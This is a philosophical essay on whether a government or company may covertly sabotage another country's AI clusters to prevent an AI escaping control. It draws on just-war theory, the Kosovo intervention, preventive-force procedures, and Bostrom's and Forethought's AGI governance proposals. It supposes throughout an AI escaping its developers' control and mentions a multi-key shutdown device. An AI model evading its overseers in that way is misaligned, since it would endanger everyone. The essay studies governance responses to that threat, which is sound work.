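Yitzhak Benbaji, in *Legitimate Authority in War*, lists legitimate authority among the six traditional conditions of a just war. That authority is usually a state that represents its citizens and that other countries recognise as doing so. Thomas Aquinas gave one reason for this condition in the thirteenth century when he argued that a private person with a grievance could take it to a superior's court and so had no need to start a war.

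The traditional condition rules out version one but not version three, because it requires A's government to represent only A's citizens. No one thought Britain needed authority over the Germans before it could fight them in 1939, so the second step of the owners' argument is false as a general rule about force. The owners can reply that Germany had lost its claim to be left alone by invading Poland, whereas B has attacked nobody. On that narrower reading, a country needs authority over people only if they have done nothing to make force against them permissible.

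Many recent philosophers go further and drop the traditional condition. Parry (2017), in *Legitimate Authority and the Ethics of War*, calls them reductivists, because they think the morality of war reduces to the morality of violence between individuals. In their view, two things can justify killing someone who hasn't agreed to it. The person may be *liable*, meaning he has lost his usual protection by contributing to an unjust threat, or killing him may be the *lesser evil*, because it prevents a much greater harm to others. Neither justification requires a government's approval, so they think a declaration of war or a uniform makes no difference to whether a killing is justified.

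Cécile Fabre, a leading reductivist, concludes in *Cosmopolitan War* (2012) that individuals can wage war "in a private capacity". Magnus Reitberger reaches a similar conclusion in *License to kill* (2013), arguing from the right of self-defence and the need to protect basic human rights. If they are right, the company in version one doesn't act wrongly merely because it is a company.

It would still have to show that the owners and engineers in B are liable or that disabling their machines is the lesser evil. The engineers mean no harm and think their work is safe. Jeff McMahan, another reductivist, describes a careful driver whose well-kept car goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian. He thinks the pedestrian may use force against the driver, because the driver chose to do something that carried a small risk to others. B's engineers might be liable in the same way if their AI is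 about to escape their control. If it isn't, they threaten no one, and the company is an attacker. The company's sincerity would help excuse it, but the engineers would still have their rights.

The large clusters also have other users, such as a hospital that reads its scans on the same chips. These users contribute to no threat, so the company would have to justify harming them as the lesser evil, and whether it can depends heavily on the probabilities and death tolls involved. Suppose that B's project would kill all eight billion people with probability *p*, that the operation would certainly prevent this, and that the operation has a 2% chance of starting a war that kills one billion. The expected deaths are 20 million from the war and 8 billion × *p* from B's project, so the project's are higher only when *p* is above 0.25%. Serious people put the danger from advanced AI both well above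 and well below that figure. Anyone who also counts the people who would otherwise live in later centuries will think the operation worthwhile at a far smaller *p*.

Fabre's critics object that she treats people's rights as clearer than they are. Anna Stilz, in *Authority, Self-Determination, and Community in Cosmopolitan War*, argues that authoritative institutions help to specify people's rights and duties, which may leave less room for private war than Fabre allows. AI is a good example. People impose some risk on each other by driving, flying aeroplanes or running nuclear reactors, and no fact of nature settles how much is too much. If one country considers a one-in-a-million chance of disaster acceptable and another considers one in a hundred acceptable, they need a shared limit before either can say that the other has exceeded it.

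This is a good reply to Fabre, and it also counts against version three. A's legislature can set the acceptable risk for A but not for B, whose engineers would be breaking a limit that A had chosen and possibly kept secret.

### Rescue and refusal

A passer-by who breaks down a neighbour's door to put out a fire needs no authority over the neighbour. Perhaps A's government should likewise save people in B whether or not it governs them. The philosopher Joel Feinberg described a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. Most people think the hiker acts rightly but should compensate the owner afterwards. By that reasoning, A could be right to disable the clusters and still owe compensation to their innocent owners. The legal plea of necessity does not settle whether such compensation is due.

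But B doesn't want the help, and Parry thinks refusal matters. In his example, Angela unjustly attacks Vicky, who competently refuses Rachel's help. It seems wrong for Rachel to defend Vicky against her will, even though Angela is liable to defensive force. Parry uses this to defend part of the traditional condition. On his account, a government has the authority to wage war if the people it is fighting for have authorized it.

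B's people could therefore refuse A's defense for themselves, but not on behalf of people in A, whom the same AI would kill. Parry considers ten kidnapped members of a religious group whose captors are torturing them. Eight refuse an armed rescue because they are committed to nonviolence, and two want it. He thinks the rescuer may go ahead, because the eight can't give up the other two's lives. Likewise, A's government could say that it is defending its own citizens and that people in B happen to benefit.

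This is A's best answer. It makes the operation an act of national self-defence, which citizens ordinarily authorize their government to carry out. It also gives the government a mandate the company lacks, since voters choose a government partly to protect them and nobody asked the company to do so.

But Parry also gives three reasons why a war may need wider consent than the kidnapping does, and all of them apply to the operation. A war can affect things people hold in common, such as political independence, and a collective vote seems appropriate for those. It can endanger the people it is supposed to help. And it can harm bystanders, which is harder to justify if the beneficiaries don't want the benefit. The operation overrides B's and D's right to make their own AI policy, and might start a war in which their citizens die.

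Philosophers call the question of whose consent is enough the demos problem, after the Greek word for a people. A vote can settle a question only once somebody has decided who may vote, and different electorates give different answers. Parry points out that in an ordinary humanitarian intervention it would be absurd to poll the people committing the massacre. It is less clear whether to include their uninvolved neighbours, who might have to take in refugees, or the taxpayers in the intervening country, who would pay for it. The electorate is easier to identify in the test case, because an uncontrollable AI or a large war would threaten everyone. Everyone therefore has a claim to be asked, and A's government represents only a small part of them.

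Someone who expects extinction will object that it matters little who has authority if everyone will otherwise die. That is true if the danger is certain and the operation will work, and even a strict defender of B's rights would probably want A to act then. But B's leaders would not share A's certainty. People need an authority mainly to settle disagreements about what to do, including disputes like this one over whether B's project is safe. If sincere certainty were enough to justify acting without an authority, B could use the same reasoning to justify attacking A's AI.

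### Could expertise give A authority?

The third step of the argument, that a government's authority comes from the people it governs, can also be challenged. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that authority comes from being useful. As Parry explains it, one person has authority over another on a subject if the second would do better, by his own reasons, to follow the first's instructions than his own judgement. A patient who knows no medicine has this kind of reason to obey a good doctor. If A's government understands AI much better than B's engineers do, perhaps it has authority over them on AI.

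But this kind of authority works by giving instructions. A doctor can tell a patient to stop smoking but can't break into his house and destroy the cigarettes. In version three, A gives B no instruction. A could have published its evidence and told B to stop. B might then have had good reason to listen, but only if it could tell that A was a reliable judge and wasn't just protecting its own lead.

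Raz's theory applies better to the people who carry out the order. Parry uses it to argue, cautiously, that soldiers can be bound to obey some mistaken commands, because a soldier who second-guesses every order will make more mistakes than one who generally obeys a reliable commander. A soldier isn't bound if the mistake is obvious, or if he has good evidence that his superiors are incompetent or lying.

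An engineer in version three could defend herself this way if the government had a reliable process for judging such threats. She couldn't in version two, because the official gave no order. Governments have more practice than companies in deciding when to use force, but none has had to judge whether another country's AI was about to escape control. A formal order may reduce the engineer's share of the blame, but it wouldn't weaken the complaint of the people whose machines she disables.

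### Kosovo

NATO's war over Kosovo is the hardest case for anyone who thinks authority is essential. On 24 March 1999 the alliance, then 19 countries, began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its forces from killing and expelling ethnic Albanians in its province of Kosovo. The UN Security Council had not authorized the bombing, and Russia and China would have vetoed any resolution that did. NATO bombed for 78 days and killed about 500 civilians. Meanwhile, Yugoslav forces drove more than 800,000 people out of the province before withdrawing.

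An independent commission set up on Sweden's initiative judged in 2000 that NATO's intervention in Kosovo was "illegal but legitimate". It was illegal because the Security Council had not approved it, and legitimate, in the commission's view, because diplomacy had run out and the war freed most of Kosovo's people from a long period of oppression. Neither reason depends on the authority of NATO's governments, so the commission could accept that they had no right to rule Kosovo and still think they were right to rescue people there. The case therefore supports the idea that a good enough cause can justify force without authority, but not the idea that approval by a few governments can make up for a weaker cause.

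The facts were also much clearer than they would be in the test case. International monitors had seen the bodies of dozens of villagers at Račak that January. Most of the province's Albanians, who made up the great majority of its population, wanted NATO to intervene. In B, no one has died and few people think they need rescuing.

The commission used "legitimate" mainly in the moral sense. In the sociological sense the war was much more controversial. When Russia asked the Security Council to demand an end to the bombing, it lost by 12 votes to 3. But in April 2000 the Group of 77, an organisation of 133 developing countries, rejected what it called the "so-called 'right' of humanitarian intervention". Friends of Europe's *Kosovo 25 years on* notes that Russia has made much of the missing resolution, while others hold that a resolution isn't essential if a single member is abusing its veto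 to thwart the majority. That argument would be hard to use against B, because if B had a veto and used it to prevent an attack on its own industry, most governments would consider that a proper use of the veto.

If authority isn't essential to a rescue, somebody still has to choose among the possible rescuers. James Pattison's book *Humanitarian Intervention and the Responsibility to Protect* (2010) argues that an intervener's legitimacy comes in degrees and depends mostly on how well it is likely to protect people, but also on whether it obeys the rules of war and considers the opinions of its own citizens and of the people it wants to help. By these criteria, A's government would be more legitimate than the company. It has diplomats who might dissuade B from retaliating, and it eventually has to answer to voters. But because the operation is secret, the government can't find out in time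 what its voters think, and neither it nor the company has asked anyone in B.

### Review before and after

In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane tried to design a procedure that would give outsiders some control over such decisions. The article covers military action against harm that is neither happening nor imminent, which is how most people would describe the threat from B. They think such action can be justified, but only within institutions that hold both its supporters and its opponents to account.

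A state that wanted to act would first sign a contract with a diverse group of other states. It would present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to let an impartial body investigate afterwards. If the investigators found that it had misled the Council or used disproportionate force, it would face penalties. States that had wrongly opposed the action could face penalties too. To stop a powerful country from refusing to pay, the scheme could require it to put money in escrow beforehand, as the United States and Iran did when they settled the hostage crisis in 1981. If the Council blocked the action, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar rules.

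Buchanan and Keohane were writing soon after the American invasion of Iraq, which the Bush administration had justified mainly by claiming that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Nine months later, the administration had found none. Under Buchanan and Keohane's proposal, the United States would have faced consequences for that failure.

Their procedure would improve version three a good deal, because A would have to convince people it didn't employ, and the owners in B and D would have a fund to claim against. Like any open debate, the procedure would also warn B, even if A presented only its evidence about the danger and not its planned response.

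The two kinds of penalty are also unbalanced when the risk is extinction. The investigators could punish A if the Council let it act and it was wrong. But if the Council stopped A and B's AI then killed everyone, no investigators would be left to punish the states that had voted no. Those states would still have a strong reason to be careful, since they would die too, but the scheme would not add to it.

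Finally, investigators would need evidence of whether B's AI would have escaped control. Inspectors could search Iraq for weapons, but these investigators would be judging something that never happened, and their best evidence would be the model itself. If A burned out the chips and destroyed the model, nobody could check, which is another reason for A to lock the clusters instead.

### Is a shareholder's vote a say?

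In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) doubts that a public project would represent more people than a private one, which defenders of state control often assume. He suggests leaving AGI to companies whose shares anyone in the world can buy, under government regulation and with guarantees against nationalization. The United States has about 4.2% of the world's population, so an American national project would exclude the rest from ownership and influence.

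He compares the two arrangements with the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It is calculated from the Lorenz curve, which plots the combined share held by each fraction of the world's population, counting up from the person with the smallest share. If *B* is the area under the curve, the Gini coefficient is 1 − 2*B*. It is 0 if everyone has the same share and close to 1 if one person has everything.

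For the national project, Bostrom assumes that every American has an equal say and that no foreigner has any. The curve stays at zero for the first 95.8% of the line and then rises straight to 1. The area under it is a triangle with a base of 0.042 and a height of 1, so *B* is 0.021 and the coefficient is 0.958. He knows of no precise figure for share ownership around the world. The coefficient for wealth of all kinds is about 0.89, and since financial assets are more concentrated than other wealth, he guesses that the figure for shares is 0.90 to 0.92. By this measure, share ownership worldwide would be slightly less unequal than say over the national project.

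The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is less informative than it seems. When everyone in a group has an equal say and everyone else has none, the coefficient is 1 minus the group's share of the world's population. India has about 18% of that population, so an Indian national project would score about 0.82, far better than worldwide shareholding, but few people outside India would accept that as a reason to let India disable their computers.

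Owning a share also doesn't necessarily give someone much of a vote. Bostrom's example has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, and he suggests giving some of the most powerful class to founders. The numbers are illustrative, and he would like votes to be widely spread. But if founders held 1% of the company in 1,000-vote shares and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. The coefficient for influence would then be close to 1, whatever the coefficient for ownership was.

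He acknowledges that people in poor countries would have very little influence per person, and asks what the realistic alternatives would give them. A government, charity or pension fund could buy shares on their behalf. This is a reasonable answer about who gets the profits. A national project would pay a Kenyan farmer nothing, while shares might at least earn her pension fund a dividend.

Shares are a poor way to give people a say in the operation itself. Shareholders elect directors but rarely vote on specific actions. Their votes increase with the money they invest, which is a fair way to divide returns but has no connection with how much each person stands to lose in a war. And if the owner of a cluster in D held shares in A's company, losing a vote at its annual meeting wouldn't oblige her to let the company wreck her property. Bostrom wants open investment to make a confrontation less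 likely, since foreigners with a stake in the leading company have less reason to race against it or sabotage it. He doesn't claim that it would give them an adequate say in the operation.

The equal say he grants to Americans is just as unreal in version three, because one person signs the order and nearly all other Americans know as little about it as the people in B do.

### What a coalition would have that A lacks

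Forethought prefers a project run by a coalition of democracies, which would partly address this problem. If several governments shared control and one became authoritarian, the others could resist. Forethought doesn't propose including every country, mainly because the United States would be unlikely to give up that much power. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the army would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

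Forethought adds that including everyone would bring only a modest gain. Going from one ruler to a hundred million voters increases the number of people represented a hundred-million-fold, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion increases it only about tenfold. This may be a good way to estimate how many moral outlooks will shape the future, but it doesn't explain to an owner in B why she is among the people left out.

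Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty whose nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Together they have about 9% of the world's population. If each of those people had an equal say in the coalition and everyone else had none, the Gini coefficient for influence would be about 0.91, roughly the same as Bostrom's estimate for shareholding.

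The United States would have 52% of the votes, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Countries in good standing with the project would share 10%, and later members could buy the rest. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, which include enforcing the project's agreements, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders.

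Suppose A is the United States and D is one of the other founders. All nine founders together have 67% of the votes, barely more than two-thirds. If the eight smaller founders split their 15% evenly and D voted against disabling its own clusters, the remaining founders would have about 65%, and A would have to win over some later members. D could therefore make A persuade other governments, which it can't do in version three.

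This depends on whether the operation counts as a major decision. Disabling a member's clusters to enforce the treaty presumably would. Attacking a country outside the project with an AI the project had already deployed might not, in which case the United States could order it with its own 52%.

The treaty invites every country to join, including China, but B might well decline to pay for a minority share in a project that the United States controls. The draft offers countries that stay out part of the profits, access to some of the models, a fair share of newly valuable resources, and a promise that members won't use AI to violate their sovereignty. To keep these benefits, they could not attack members or train any model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations without the project's permission. B's clusters exist to train larger models. If B trained one, it would break a limit it had no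 vote on and lose the promise about its sovereignty, and the same training run might lead the coalition to attack it.

Forethought admits in a note that the arrangement underrepresents most of humanity and suggests it may be the best the United States would accept. The draft's author has since become more doubtful that an international project is desirable at all.

A coalition that disabled B's clusters anyway would owe B much more than the draft promises. Like Feinberg's hiker, it should compensate the owners who had done nothing wrong. It should hand over its evidence, and since it had stopped B from building a powerful AI, it should share what its own AI produced whether or not B was in good standing. B would also need protection against the coalition's next use of that AI. Bostrom describes a device that might help, although he intended it to protect foreign investors. Several countries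 each hold a cryptographic key, and the AI's data centres run only while enough of them keep sending signed messages. If B held a key, it couldn't shut down the coalition's AI alone, but it could do so with enough other countries that also feared it.
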